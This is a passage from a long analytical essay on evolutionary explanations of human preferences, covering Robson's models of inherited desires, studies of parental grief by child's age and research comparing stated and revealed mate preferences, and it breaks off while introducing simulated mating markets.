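If natural selection favours only traits that lead to more descendants, it may seem odd that people want food, sex or warmth for their own sake. It would seem simpler for them to want only offspring and to pursue everything else as a means to having them.

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, answers that no one has enough children to learn from. Robson and Robalino give an example. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has the odds reversed. Someone who wants only offspring tries each once and sticks with whichever produced more, tossing a coin if they tie. A wins outright with probability 4/9, and the two tie with probability 4/9, so this person settles on A with probability

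4/9 + ½ × 4/9 = 2/3

and chooses wrongly a third of the time. Someone born with a liking for A is always right. The liking carries information from thousands of ancestors' lives, which is far more than one person could gather.

Fixed instructions for behaviour would not work, because local conditions change too quickly. People could not inherit knowledge of which hillside has berries this month, but they could inherit a liking for a varied diet and search for the food themselves. Robson compares this to a chess program, which cannot calculate every line through to checkmate, so it looks a few moves ahead and scores the resulting position by the pieces left on the board. Pieces have no value in themselves under the rules of chess, but a program that assigns them value wins more games.

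Luis Rayo and Arthur Robson argue in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2013) that the strength of a desire should depend on what the person doesn't know as well as on the desire's contribution to fitness. In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose that a piece of fruit adds 10 units to a person's fitness. Someone who wanted offspring and fully understood the value of fruit would already want it as much as they should, so an added craving would lead to overeating. Someone who had no idea that fruit mattered would need a craving worth the full 10. If the person's own understanding already led them to value the fruit at 7, the best craving would be worth 3.

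On this argument, the strength of a desire can't be inferred from ancestral benefits alone, because two things that did equal good could produce very unequal desires if our ancestors understood one better than the other. A theorist would also need to know what people understood about food, illness and childbirth hundreds of thousands of years ago, and fossils preserve very little evidence of that. The argument also gives a reason, besides the abundance of sugar, why cravings can misfire today. People now know a good deal about nutrition, but they still have cravings suited to ancestors who did not.

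In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* (2003), the philosopher Jack Vromen examined Robson's evolutionary scenarios and was not persuaded that they give the economist's picture of human choice a biological foundation. The example of options A and B shows that an inborn liking beats learning from one's own children, but it does not compare that liking with copying successful neighbours or with having separate drives that are never weighed on a common scale. Robson and Robalino themselves call for models in which people inherit some preferences through genes and acquire others by imitation, and say that they left culture out for simplicity.

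Some evidence does show brains putting different options on a common scale. In one study of two monkeys, researchers used choices between gambles to work out how much each monkey valued different amounts of juice. The firing rates of its dopamine-producing neurons closely followed these values. This supports the economist's picture, but the support comes from the animals' choices and brain recordings, not from the argument about selection, which was a reason to look for such evidence.

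### Preferences about other people

Preferences about other people are harder to derive because how well they serve someone depends on how others respond. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach in 1992. In such models, people inherit preferences that determine their strategies, and strategies determine evolutionary success (Alger 2023, *Evolutionarily stable preferences*). Selection therefore acts on preferences only through what they lead people and those around them to do.

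A hypothetical game shows how a preference that seems to put its owner at a disadvantage can spread. The first player can play safe, which gives both players 2, or trust the second. If trusted, the second player can share, which gives each player 3, or grab 5 and leave the first with nothing. Suppose some people dislike grabbing so much that they always share.

If everyone can see who dislikes grabbing, people with that dislike earn 3 because others trust them, while selfish people earn 2 because nobody does. The dislike spreads because it is visible, even though it makes people turn down a larger payoff.

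If preferences are hidden, the first player has to go by how common sharers are, and does better by trusting as long as they make up more than two-thirds of the population. While they do, sharers earn 3 and grabbers earn 5, so grabbers increase. Once sharers fall below two-thirds, trust stops and everyone earns 2. The critic on LessWrong, who held that humans evolved to profess altruism whether or not they feel it, in effect assumed that preferences are hidden or easy to fake. People can judge each other's characters to some extent but are sometimes fooled, so neither version of the game is quite right. We can't tell from the logic of selection where between the two our ancestors' situation fell.

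Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, whose finding that selection can favour mixtures of selfishness and morality came up earlier, studied the hidden case and changed something else, namely who meets whom. In their model, the preference that selection favours is

(1 − κ) × my payoff + κ × my payoff if everyone acted as I do

The second part resembles Immanuel Kant's test of asking what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. The weight κ (kappa) runs from 0 for a purely selfish person to 1 for a purely Kantian one. Alger and Weibull found that selection favours a κ equal to the assortment, σ (sigma), which is roughly how much more likely people with a rare inherited preference are to meet someone who has it than other people are.

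Suppose helping costs the helper 1 and gives the other person 3. Someone with weight κ counts the full cost plus κ times the 3 they would receive if everyone helped, so they help if 3κ is more than 1. A rare gene for helping costs each carrier 1 and brings in 3 when the partner also carries it, which happens with probability σ. It therefore spreads if 3σ is more than 1, the same condition with σ in place of κ. When people interact at random, σ is 0 and selfish people do better. Between full siblings σ is ½, so the gene gains half a unit per encounter on average and purely selfish people become rarer. Between half-siblings σ is ¼, and the gene loses a quarter of a unit. People who always did whatever was best for the pair would still help a half-sibling, because helping raises the pair's total by 2, and so they would die out.

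Selfishness and concern for the common good can therefore each fail, depending on who meets whom. This is a problem for the LessWrong critic's inference from "self-preservation is an adaptation" to a figure for how much people care about strangers, because in this model that figure depends on σ. Our ancestors lived in small groups that included many relatives, so σ was probably above zero, but nobody measured it, and it would have differed between a hunt with one's brothers and a meeting with outsiders.

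Researchers can instead estimate κ from behaviour. Boris van Leeuwen and Alger, in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (2024), had subjects play games of trust, cooperation and bargaining for money, and fitted a model that allowed for selfishness, envy, concern for others and a Kantian component. Preferences varied considerably, but two or three types described the subjects reasonably well. The theory gave the researchers a reason to include a Kantian term, which economists had mostly left out of such models, but they needed the experiment to estimate how large it was in different people.

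### Predictions and later explanations

Robson and Robalino make some of their broadest claims for a model of how desires adjust to circumstances. It starts from the fact that brains are noisy and cannot tell every outcome apart. Suppose a person can tell only whether an outcome lies above or below a single threshold. When two options fall on the same side, the person has to guess. The best place for the threshold is the middle of the range of outcomes the person usually meets, where the person picks the worse option a quarter of the time. With nine thresholds, spaced so that outcomes are equally likely to fall into each gap, the error rate drops to one in twenty.

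In such a model, how good something seems depends on its rank among the things a person is used to. When life improves, satisfaction jumps, then falls back as the thresholds adjust. If life keeps improving, the thresholds never fully adjust, so the model predicts that people will like a rising income for its own sake. Robson and Robalino connect these results with a study in which students in Michigan and California were about equally satisfied with life, although those in Michigan expected Californians to be happier. They also cite the wages of airline pilots and intercity bus drivers, which rise with years of service more than training or improved performance seems to justify.

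The model connects findings that otherwise look unrelated, which is some support for it. But both studies appeared in the 1990s, before Robson published the first version of the model in 2001, so we can't tell whether someone who started from noisy brains and natural selection would have derived these preferences without already knowing the findings. The same doubt applies to the catastrophes that raise the discount rate to 5.5% and to Rogers's result that young adults are impatient.

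Two predictions hold even when the details of the models change: people should want many things besides offspring, and they should be more willing to make sacrifices for those who share their inherited dispositions. Both predictions give the direction of a preference but not its strength. The prediction about shared risk depends more on the details of the models, but unlike the others, it was tested in an experiment whose result nobody knew beforehand.

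Robson and Robalino propose another such test. If the discount rate follows mortality, populations whose ancestors died young should be less patient today. Surveys have already found large differences in patience between countries, but the test still needs an estimate of how many people died, and at what ages, in each of those places over the last few thousand years.

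## A prediction from ancestral conditions tested by questionnaire: parental grief

For a few hunter-gatherer peoples, researchers have records of who died and at what age. In 1989 Charles Crawford, Brenda Salter and Kerry Jang used one set of these records in *Human Grief*, a study of how much parents grieve for a dead child. The strength of grief is a clue to people's preferences, since they tend to grieve most over the losses they most wanted to prevent.

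The prediction starts from reproductive value, the number of children that a person of a given age can still expect to have. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all newborns live to 15 and that those who do have four children on average. A newborn can then expect two children, a 15-year-old four, and a woman of 45 almost none. Reproductive value rises through childhood as the child survives its early dangers, peaks around puberty and then falls. If selection matched parents' feelings to reproductive value, parents should grieve most for a child who dies near puberty.

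In modern Canada the curve has a different shape, because nearly every newborn grows up. If 99% reach 15 and have 1.7 children each, a newborn can expect to have 1.68 children and a 15-year-old 1.7. Parents whose grief followed Canadian conditions would therefore grieve about as much for a baby as for a teenager, whereas grief that followed ancestral conditions would be greater for the teenager.

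Crawford, Salter and Jang asked Canadian adults to imagine that two sons, or two daughters, of different ages had died in a car accident, and to judge which death would cause the parent more grief. The ten ages were one day and 1, 2, 6, 10, 13, 17, 20, 30 and 50 years. They turned the choices into scores with a method that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone developed in the 1920s, which treats each judgement as a true difference plus random noise that follows a bell curve. If people split evenly between two ages, the ages get the same score. If 84% choose the ten-year-old over the baby, the ten-year-old scores one unit higher, and if 98% do, about two units higher. The scores have no natural zero, so they don't measure how severe anyone's grief is. They also depend on how much people agree, so a small difference that everybody notices can look like a large one.

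The scores rose until just before adolescence and then fell. Their correlation with Canadian reproductive value was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. With the reproductive value of the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people of southern Africa, it was 0.92. When the researchers separated male from female judges and sons from daughters, the correlations were still above 0.8.

Yudkowsky praised the study in *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment*. He counted it as an advance prediction because nobody would have thought to run the experiment without evolutionary psychology. He also thought it showed the difference between an adaptation and a motive. If parents were calculating reproductive value, even subconsciously, their grief would match values based on Canadian birth and death rates. Instead, it seems to match the ancestral conditions in which it evolved, as the taste for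 sugar does. On this reading, parents care about children for the children's own sake, and reproductive value explains only why that care evolved.

The distinction is good, but the study supports it less firmly than Yudkowsky suggests. Grief that does not follow Canadian birth rates is evidence against parents making an accurate calculation. They could still be calculating from outdated assumptions, and they may also respond to signs of a child's prospects without realising it.

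### Ten points on a smooth curve

Yudkowsky gives the sample as 221 people and treats that number, together with the correlation, as strong evidence. A reader who worked through the paper's method reported 436, which is more likely to be right. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the correlation is across only ten ages. More judges would make each age's score more precise but wouldn't add data points to the correlation.

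If we treat the ages as ten independent observations, the 95% interval for the !Kung correlation runs from about 0.69 to 0.98, and the interval for the Canadian one from about 0.02 to 0.9. These intervals are wide and overlap, and they should be even wider, because people feel much the same about a one-year-old as about a two-year-old, so the ages aren't independent.

Smooth curves can also correlate highly even when they peak at different ages. For example, two invented curves might both start at 50 at birth, climb in a straight line to 100, and fall in a straight line to zero at age 50, with one peaking at 13 and the other at 20. These would be quite different predictions about grief, yet at the study's ten ages the curves have a correlation of 0.93, which drops to 0.80 without the fifty-year-olds. Smoothness can't be the whole explanation for the !Kung result, since the Canadian curve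 is smooth too and its correlation was only 0.64. But a correlation of 0.92 is weak evidence that grief peaks at exactly the age the theory predicts.

One could also predict a similar curve without evolutionary reasoning. Parents have had little time to get to know a baby, so grief might grow with the years they have shared, then shrink as the child becomes independent and has less life left to lose. Yudkowsky says that grief follows the child's future and not the parents' past investment. This fits the later ages, when investment keeps growing while grief falls. During childhood, however, investment and grief rise together, and the difference between the !Kung and Canadian curves probably comes mostly from the youngest children.

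The judges were imagining other people's grief, and many may not have been parents. Yudkowsky admits this weakness but defends the use of imagined grief, arguing that the thought of losing a child leads a parent to protect it. This defence would be stronger if the study had asked parents about their own children. The judges may instead have reported a shared belief about which deaths are most tragic. What people say can also differ from what they do, as research on mate choice has found.

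A more basic difficulty is that reproductive value, as the study used it, does not account for the effect of parents' care. Selection favours a feeling because of what it makes parents do, so the strength of the feeling should depend on how much their care improves a child's prospects. A newborn dies without care, while a 17-year-old usually does not, so a theorist could have predicted that parents would be most attached to babies. Robson and Szentes made a related objection to Rogers's discount rate.

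Selection may not have shaped grief directly. Yudkowsky takes for granted that it created parental grief from scratch. The psychiatrist Nesse (2005), in *An Evolutionary Framework for Understanding Grief*, says this is unknown, though he has no doubt that selection shaped the mental mechanisms that grief comes from. Grief comes too late to help the child who died. Reynolds, Boutwell and colleagues (2020), in *Child mortality and parental grief*, point out that many ancestral parents lost children and that prolonged grief probably lowered their fitness, which makes its persistence a puzzle. Grief might be a by-product of an attachment that protects living children. *Grief Functions as an Honest Indicator of Commitment* proposes instead that grief is a sign of commitment that is hard to fake, and that selection favoured it because of how other people chose their companions. That proposal gives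 no obvious reason to expect grief to peak for children just before adolescence.

### People who had lost someone

Three years before the Canadian study, Littlefield and Rushton (1986), in *When a Child Dies*, asked 263 bereaved parents to rate their own grief and that of other family members, including the child's grandparents. A maternal grandmother can be sure that the child is her descendant, because both links between them run through mothers. For a maternal grandfather or a paternal grandmother, one link runs through a father, who might not be the biological father. For a paternal grandfather, both links run through fathers. The grief ratings followed this order, highest for maternal grandmothers and lowest for paternal grandfathers.

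The result is impressive for a theory about genes, but it may have causes other than doubt about paternity. Maternal grandmothers often look after the children most. And if mothers supplied more of the ratings than fathers, they probably saw more grief among their own relatives than among their husbands' relatives.

The results for sons and daughters support the theory less clearly. Parents grieved more for healthy boys than for any other group, and about equally for healthy girls, unhealthy girls and unhealthy boys. Every child has one father and one mother, so where the sexes are equally common, sons and daughters have the same number of children on average. A theorist can still explain the extra grief for healthy sons by adding that men's reproductive success varies more than women's, so a healthy son might leave unusually many descendants. But by the same reasoning, parents should grieve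 less for an unhealthy son than for an unhealthy daughter, and they grieved about equally for both. The main findings do not cover the child's age, so the study provides little evidence about the curve that Crawford, Salter and Jang drew.

Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share half on average, so if grief increases with relatedness, people who have lost an identical twin should grieve more than people who have lost a fraternal twin. Segal and Bouchard (1993), in *Grief Intensity Following the Loss of a Twin and Other Relatives*, surveyed 49 surviving identical twins and 19 surviving fraternal twins, and the identical twins reported more grief. The two groups combined also reported more grief for their twin than for their mothers, fathers or grandparents.

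Nineteen is a small group, but a larger one would still leave the main question open. Identical twins look alike, often grow up treated as a pair and tend to be close, and closeness alone could produce the grief. This is compatible with an evolutionary account, because nobody can perceive genes directly, so an evolved tendency to favour kin would have to work through cues such as familiarity. But a psychologist who knew only that people grieve most for those they are closest to could have predicted the same result.

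*Grief and burial in the American southwest* looks for evidence in behaviour. It examines grave goods from La Ciudad, an ancient Hohokam site, and finds support for the idea that reproductive value and grief influenced what mourners buried with the dead. The value of a person's labour also fits the goods, and the two explanations are hard to separate because people in their prime can both work hard and have children. The analysis also puts the highest reproductive value in young adulthood, whereas the Canadian judges' grief ratings peaked before adolescence. If grave goods for young adults and grief for ten-year-olds both count as confirmation, the prediction is less precise than a correlation of 0.92 suggests.

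### How much must a theorist know about the past?

Some philosophers doubt that evolutionary psychologists can make well-founded predictions at all. David Buller, who wrote the critique *Adapting Minds*, argues in Scientific American's *Evolution of the Mind* that they face a dilemma. We can be certain that our ancestors had to attract mates, but every species has to do that, and knowing it would not let anyone predict that male bowerbirds build decorated bowers or that male hangingflies offer captured prey. Predicting a particular psychology requires a much more exact description of the problem our ancestors faced. Buller says such descriptions are speculative because fossils preserve very little about social life and living hunter-gatherers differ widely from one another.

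He adds that a species' existing traits help determine which problems it faces. Stones on the ground matter to a thrush, which uses them to break snail shells, but not to a woodpecker. Selection also works by modifying existing traits, so a theorist would need to know what ancestral minds were like beforehand to work out how they evolved. For grief, that includes how ancestral parents became attached to their children before selection adjusted the attachment to age.

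Reproductive value partly avoids the dilemma because it is far more exact than "protect your children", yet demographers can calculate it from births and deaths. The curve's general shape does not depend on the !Kung being typical, since it will rise and then fall in any population where many small children die and women stop having children in middle age. This fits the reply by Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023), in *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?*, that the assumptions evolutionary psychologists make about the past are mostly uncontroversial: there were males and females, plants and animals, threats and allies. They add that these researchers use the past as a source of hypotheses about how minds work now.

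Buller's objection applies more strongly to the figure of 0.92 than to the general shape. The figure comes from one people, the !Kung, whose neighbours had pushed them onto poorer land and whose way of life had changed a good deal. Researchers could repeat the comparison with other foragers, such as the Hadza of Tanzania. *Controversies and Unfinished Business in Hadza Demography* discusses Hadza births and deaths alongside the !Kung study. Similar results would answer the worry that the !Kung are unusual, but they would not rule out the rival explanations, since a parent's growing familiarity with a child would fit the Hadza curve too.

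Buller's broader attack on the field drew strong replies. *Debunking Adapting Minds* (2006), a review in *Philosophy of Science*, argues that the attack fails, and some defenders complained that evolutionary psychologists already accepted many of his alternatives. But the grief study fits his remark that questionnaire results look compelling mainly when researchers neglect rival explanations.

Subrena Smith, another philosopher, makes a more radical objection, which she calls the matching problem, in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2019). To explain a present-day mechanism by its evolution, researchers must identify a particular ancestral mechanism, show that the present-day one does what the ancestral one was selected to do, and show that it does so because it descends from it. In a summary of the paper for ProSocial World, *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn't Possible*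 (2020), she adds that a resemblance between ancient and modern minds would not be enough, because similar experiences could produce similar minds in each generation. Ancestral and Canadian parents might both grieve more for a ten-year-old than for a baby because they had spent ten years with the child.

Smith also sees no principled way to count mechanisms. Evading predators can be one problem or many smaller ones, and the number of mechanisms a theorist looks for depends on how finely the theorist divides the problem. Grief raises the same difficulty, because selection could have produced either a mechanism for grief over children or one for attachment in general that also operates when a spouse or friend dies.

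ProSocial World's *Is Evolutionary Psychology Impossible?*, a reply by an evolutionary psychologist, accepts most of Smith's premises but uses one of her own examples against her. Smith considers it highly plausible that the eye-blink reflex evolved to protect the eye, partly because all mammals have it. If comparing species can link the present-day reflex to its ancestral form, it can do the same for psychological traits that we share with related species. The reply concedes that traits found only in humans, such as language, are harder. For those, it recommends choosing the hypothesis that best explains all the evidence without demanding direct proof of every step, just as biologists accept that blinking has an inherited basis without having identified the genes.

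This reply works better for the general claim about grief than for the specific one. Buller himself cites the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's view that the emotional system for caring dates back to early primates, which is good reason to think that ancestral parents were attached to their young. It does not show that they would have mourned a ten-year-old more than a two-year-old, and fossils will not show that either.

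Smith's argument also bears more on explanation than on prediction. A theory can correctly predict whom people will grieve for even if it is wrong about how the mechanism evolved. The history matters when we want to trust the theory about another preference that nobody has measured. The past success then counts only if it came from getting the evolution right, not from a coincidence between two curves.

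### Why the prediction has to come first

Evolutionary psychologists have long been accused of inventing stories to fit facts they already knew. In 1992, Cosmides, Tooby and Jerome Barkow replied that the accusation did not apply to their method. Earlier researchers had often started with a present-day trait and guessed its ancestral function. Cosmides and her colleagues would instead start with the ancestral problem and predict a mechanism, which others could then test. Matsumoto (2021), in *Making Sense of the Relationship Between Adaptive Thinking and Heuristics*, reports Kevin Laland and Gillian Brown's objection that researchers who already know the trait can adjust the evolutionary scenario to fit it.

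Under Bayes' rule, how much an observation supports a theory depends on how probable the theory made it, regardless of which came first. Most of what Darwin explained by natural selection was already known, and his theory was right. The order matters in practice because people who already know a result are bad at judging how probable their theory had made it.

Suppose a theorist can think of evolutionary arguments for parental grief peaking when the child dies in babyhood, before adolescence or in adulthood, and finds all three equally convincing. The theory then gives the observed result a probability of one third, the same as picking one of the three at random. After seeing the data, the theorist may remember only the argument from reproductive value and put the probability at 90%. That multiplies the odds in favour of the theory over random guessing by 2.7, when the evidence justified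 no change. This mistake is harder to make if the theorist writes the prediction down beforehand.

By this standard the grief study does fairly well. Reproductive value was an established idea in biology, and the researchers did not derive it from observations of grief. Their reasoning also resembles what the philosopher Edouard Machery calls a bootstrap strategy, in which a researcher infers an ancestral pressure from a familiar trait and then uses that pressure to predict something new. Matsumoto worries that this can become circular if the test only confirms the observation the researcher began with. The grief study avoids this problem because the researchers started from the fact that parents grieve and predicted how the intensity of grief would vary with the child's age.

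The comparison between the Canadians and the !Kung was less risky for the theory. Nettle and Scott-Phillips say that evolved creatures should generally be highly sensitive to their circumstances. If grief had correlated at 0.92 with Canadian reproductive value and at 0.64 with that of the !Kung, a theorist could have explained the result as the mind adjusting to local conditions. For the !Kung result to count fully as a success, the researchers would have had to rule out that explanation in advance.

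The result may also have been easier to guess than Yudkowsky thought. The data were the intuitions of ordinary adults who had no theory of reproductive value to consult. Any Canadian adult who shared those intuitions, including the researchers, could have sketched a similar curve by asking themselves which deaths seemed worst.

Before the questionnaire, a theorist could argue from reproductive value, from babies' greater need for care, or from the idea that feelings should adjust to local birth and death rates. All three are respectable evolutionary arguments, and it took several hundred people's answers to show which came closest. The answers are also a better guide than the !Kung curve to which deaths Canadians consider worst for a parent, because the curve leaves about 15% of the variation between the ten ages unexplained.

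## Mate choice: theory, questionnaires and behaviour compared

The grief study compared a theory with questionnaire answers but had no behavioural data to check them against. Research on mate choice includes all three kinds of evidence. Evolutionary psychologists have predicted what men and women want in a partner, survey researchers have asked people in dozens of countries what they want, and psychologists have recorded how people feel about partners they have met.

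### Deriving the predictions

The predictions about mate choice come from parental investment theory, which the biologist Robert Trivers set out in 1972. Parental investment is anything a parent gives one child that leaves less for others. A woman must invest at least nine months of pregnancy in a child, and for most of human history she then nursed it for years, while a man can invest as little as the few minutes that sex takes. A woman therefore loses more from a bad choice of partner. Trivers argued that the sex that invests more will be choosier, and that the other sex will compete for its attention.

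To predict particular preferences, a theorist needs facts about human bodies and childhoods. Women's fertility declines through their thirties and ends at menopause, while men can father children much later. Ancestral men drawn to young women would have had more children than men drawn to old ones, so men should prefer younger partners. A man can't observe fertility directly, so he should also care about visible signs of it. In *The Role of Vision in the Emergence of Mate Preferences*, Scheller, Matorres and colleagues (2021) credit Donald Symons with the argument that such signs should matter more to men than to women. Children need food and protection for many years. A woman whose partner could provide both would have raised more children, so women should care more than men about a partner's resources. Men have often gained resources and standing as they aged, so women should also prefer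 partners older than themselves.

The prediction that women prefer older men is the weakest of these. An older man has more to give but fewer years left to give it, and his fertility declines too. A theorist could have argued from the same premises that women would want men in their prime. Human fathers also invest much more in their children than most mammal fathers do, so men looking for a long partnership should be choosy as well. The theory therefore predicts differences of degree between the sexes, but not how large they should be.

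### What people say they want

In the 1980s the psychologist David Buss tested these predictions by asking people in 37 cultures to rank 18 characteristics in a partner. Men gave more weight than women to looks and youth, while women gave more weight to financial prospects and wanted somewhat older partners. *Contrasting Computational Models of Mate Preference Integration Across 45 Countries* (Conroy-Beam, Buss and colleagues, 2019) reports a later survey that asked 14,487 people about kindness, intelligence, health, looks and financial prospects. The sexes differed in the same directions, but *Sex differences in human mate preferences vary across sex ratios* (Walter, Conroy-Beam and colleagues, 2021) reports that the size of the differences depends on the ratio of men to women.

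People might ask for everything on a questionnaire because they don't have to give up one quality to get another. To make them choose, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Chinese and UK participants' preferences for physical attractiveness and social status*, gave people a limited budget to spend on a partner's qualities. In both countries, men still spent more on looks and women more on status.

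The differences are consistent but not enormous. In a survey of 43 countries (described in the next part), heterosexual men rated the importance of looks at 8.73 on a scale from 1 to 11, and women at 8.35. Women rated earning potential at 8.74, and men at 7.50. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would rate looks higher than a randomly chosen woman about 56% of the time, and the woman would rate earning potential higher about 69% of the time.

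### How people feel about actual partners

That survey was part of the largest test so far of whether people's ideals predict their feelings. In *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024) studied 10,358 people. Two-thirds were women, many were students, and the average age was 28. Participants rated how much they wanted each of 35 traits in an ideal partner, from "loyal" to "smells good". Those in a relationship then rated their partner on the same traits, and single people rated the person they would most like to be with. Finally, all participants answered six questions about their romantic feelings for the person they had rated.

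For each participant, the researchers calculated the correlation between the 35 ideals and the 35 ratings of the real person. Someone who cares a lot about religion and little about sport, and whose partner is devout and unathletic, gets a high matching score. People with higher scores had stronger romantic feelings, with an association of 0.37, which looks like good evidence that people's stated ideals reflect what they want.

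Most of this association has another explanation. Nearly everyone wants a loyal, honest and supportive partner, and people who adore their partner tend to describe them that way. When the researchers replaced each participant's own ideals with the sample's average ideals, the association was again 0.37.

To isolate what is personal in someone's ideals, Eastwick and colleagues subtracted the sample average from every rating. The average rating for a sense of humour was 9.3, so a person who rated it 10.3 wanted humour one point more than average. After this correction the association fell to 0.19, which corresponds to less than 4% of the variation in romantic feelings. When the analysis also included how well the partner matched the average person's ideals, the association for personal ideals fell to 0.11, while the association for the average person's ideals was 0.34.

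The effect nearly vanished for individual traits, so wanting a funny partner hardly changes how much a partner's humour matters. On average, people who rated their partner one standard deviation higher on a trait reported romantic feelings 0.27 standard deviations stronger. For people whose ideal for that trait was one standard deviation above average, the figure was about 0.31. Religion was the main exception, with an effect about three times the usual size. A study would need about 4,500 participants to detect an average-sized effect reliably, which helps to explain why smaller studies had contradicted each other.

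However, people's ideals do partly predict their feelings for a later partner. In a separate American sample, 189 people reported their ideals while single and were in a relationship when researchers followed up about three and a half months later. The corrected association between how well the partner matched those ideals and feelings for the partner was 0.24. These people could not have adjusted the ideals they reported to fit a partner they had not yet started dating. Among people who were still single, the association between matching and feelings for the person they most desired was only 0.01.

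The worldwide data also show which traits people misjudge. The researchers ranked the 35 traits by how much people said they wanted them, and then by how strongly each trait was associated with romantic feelings, which they treated as the revealed preference. Women ranked "sexy" 23rd in their stated preferences, but it came fifth in their revealed ones. For men, it came 17th and sixth. Across three traits related to looks, men's stated preferences underrated the traits by about six places and women's by about 13. Men also underrated earning potential by about four places, while women overrated it by about four.

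When the comparison was based on romantic feelings, the differences between the sexes disappeared. The association between a partner's looks and romantic feelings was 0.46 for men and 0.45 for women. For earning potential, it was 0.27 for men and 0.28 for women.

These figures are less reliable because the same person described the partner and reported the feelings. Love can make a partner seem better-looking, but it probably has less effect on how good their job seems, since other people can check that. The figures may therefore exaggerate the importance of looks for both sexes. This would explain why looks rank so high, but it would explain the equal result for men and women only if love distorted women's judgement more than men's, by just enough to hide the difference.

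### Four and a half thousand blind dates

Age is a better test in this respect, because a partner's age does not depend on how much someone likes them. In *No gender differences in attraction to young partners*, Eastwick, Finkel and colleagues (2025) analysed 9,084 reports from 6,262 people who had gone on blind dates through Tawkify, an American matchmaking service for people seeking a long-term partner. The daters were 22 to 85 years old, according to UC Davis, where Eastwick works. After each date, both people reported how attracted they were and whether they wanted to meet again.

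Both sexes were slightly more attracted to younger partners. In an interview for Dolan's *Women also prefer younger romantic partners* (2025), Eastwick put the correlation at about 0.10 for both men and women, and compared it to choosing the younger of two partners 55% of the time. Nobody would notice a preference that small in their own dating life. The result for women is still surprising, because they say in nearly every survey that they want an older man.

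Clients had also told Tawkify the oldest partner they would accept, but the matchmakers sometimes ignored this limit when a couple seemed promising in other ways. Clients were no less attracted to dates who were over the limit. The results hardly depended on either person's income, although a theorist might expect women with little money of their own to be keener on older, richer men.

The two studies by Eastwick's teams, set against the surveys, give the following picture.

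| Prediction from theory | What people say | How they respond to real partners | Do all three agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men prefer younger partners | Yes | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Women prefer older partners | Yes | No, they slightly prefer younger ones | No |
| Looks matter more to men than to women | Yes, by a little | No difference | No |
| Earning potential matters more to women than to men | Yes, by more | No difference | No |

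Other behaviour fits the theory better. *Hypergamy reconsidered* (2025), a study of English marriage records, cites research on online dating in which men strongly favoured younger women and women weakly favoured older men. It also cites speed-dating research in which younger women received more positive responses. People browsing profiles see someone's age before meeting them, so they may apply the rule they would state in a survey, then forget it when they meet someone who interests them. If so, the table's third column describes behaviour after meeting, and its entries would differ for another stage of dating.

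The reason people find youth attractive is also somewhat uncertain. Scimex's *When we want kids, older dating prospects look more attractive* (2025) describes an experiment in which 149 men and 151 women rated photographs of the opposite sex. People who wanted children more showed a weaker preference for young faces. An evolved preference for youth wouldn't have to increase with a conscious wish for children, any more than sexual desire does. But someone who used the fertility argument to predict who likes youth most would have predicted the opposite.

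### First dates and filtered samples

Defenders of the evolutionary account can reply that attraction on a first date may not match people's choice of a long-term partner. Eastwick's team concede this. Nation's *Both men and women prefer younger mates, new study finds* quotes their suggestion that women may be attracted to young men at first, but that such couples are especially likely to fail before a relationship forms. Selection acted on who had children with whom, so a preference that appeared only after several dates could still have evolved. The reply is reasonable, but supporting it requires data on later dates. Accepting it also means abandoning the simpler idea that women evolved to find older men attractive.

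Another reply is that matchmakers had already selected the couples. The average woman's date was about three and a half years older than her, because the matchmakers assumed that women wanted this. Few men of 55 would have met a woman of 25. When everyone's options cover a narrow range of ages, correlations with age shrink, so a strong preference among men for much younger women could look like a weak one. Tawkify's clients, who had paid for a matchmaker, may also be less conventional than other people.

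One version of this objection fails because the researchers found that attraction declined at a steady rate with men's age. If women liked men two years older best, and the matchmakers sent them men three or four years older, the younger men in that group would be more attractive and the data would seem to show a preference for youth. But attraction should then fall faster and faster as men get further from the ideal age.

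Filtering may matter more for the result on earning potential. A woman who never considers men with poor earning prospects will end up rating a partner with better ones, and differences in income among the remaining men may have little effect on her feelings. Her preference would then have affected whom she considered before the study began. The worldwide test can't rule this out, since it relied mainly on people whom the participants had already chosen or desired. This is part of the wider problem of inferring preferences from choices.

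### Wanting someone and ending up with someone

Even a complete record of marriages would not show directly what people want, because a partner has to agree. Suppose there are three women and three men, and every man likes Ann best, then Beth, then Cara, while every woman likes Dan best, then Ed, then Finn. Ann and Dan choose each other, Beth and Ed then pair up, and Cara and Finn are left with each other. Someone who saw only the couples might conclude that Finn has a taste for women like Cara, when he would have preferred Ann or Beth. The partners in each couple are also well matched in desirability, although nobody was looking for an equal.

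Couples form at the end of a long process, and researchers usually cannot see the attempts that failed along the way. Rejected advances provide some of this missing information, so *It takes two to tango* (2025), a study of a dating app, examines unsuccessful attempts as well as matches.

The market can also produce an age gap that nobody wants. Worldwide, husbands are about four years older than their wives on average. Suppose women look for partners between the ages of 20 and 56 and men between 24 and 60, with equal numbers at every age, and everyone finds someone. The average woman in this pool is 38 and the average man is 42, so husbands must be four years older than their wives on average, whoever pairs with whom. This would be true even if both sexes preferred younger partners.

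Eastwick similarly suggests that young men become acceptable as partners later than young women do, and that older women may leave the dating pool because they don't want to nurse or support a husband. This could reconcile the blind-date result with the marriage statistics, but it leaves open why young men become acceptable later. If nobody wants to date a man of 20, that is itself a preference about age, and it could exist because women want a man who is established.

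Dolan's *Romantic age gaps evolve over time new psychology research shows* (2025) reports on records of couples from 29 countries. Men who formed relationships later in life tended to have younger partners, and women showed a weaker trend in the same direction. Evolutionary theory predicts a difference like this, but we would also expect one if many older women had left the pool of available partners.

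### Simulated mating markets

The most ambitious evolutionary reply uses computer models of mating markets. In *How Are Mate Preferences Linked with Actual Mate Selection?*, Conroy-Beam and Buss (2016) suspected that preferences seem weak because researchers test them one at a time, but people accept or reject a whole person. A partner can suit someone very well overall without being ideal in any single respect.

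They proposed that people judge a potential partner by distance. Each preference is an ideal value, and attraction falls as the partner's traits move away from those values:

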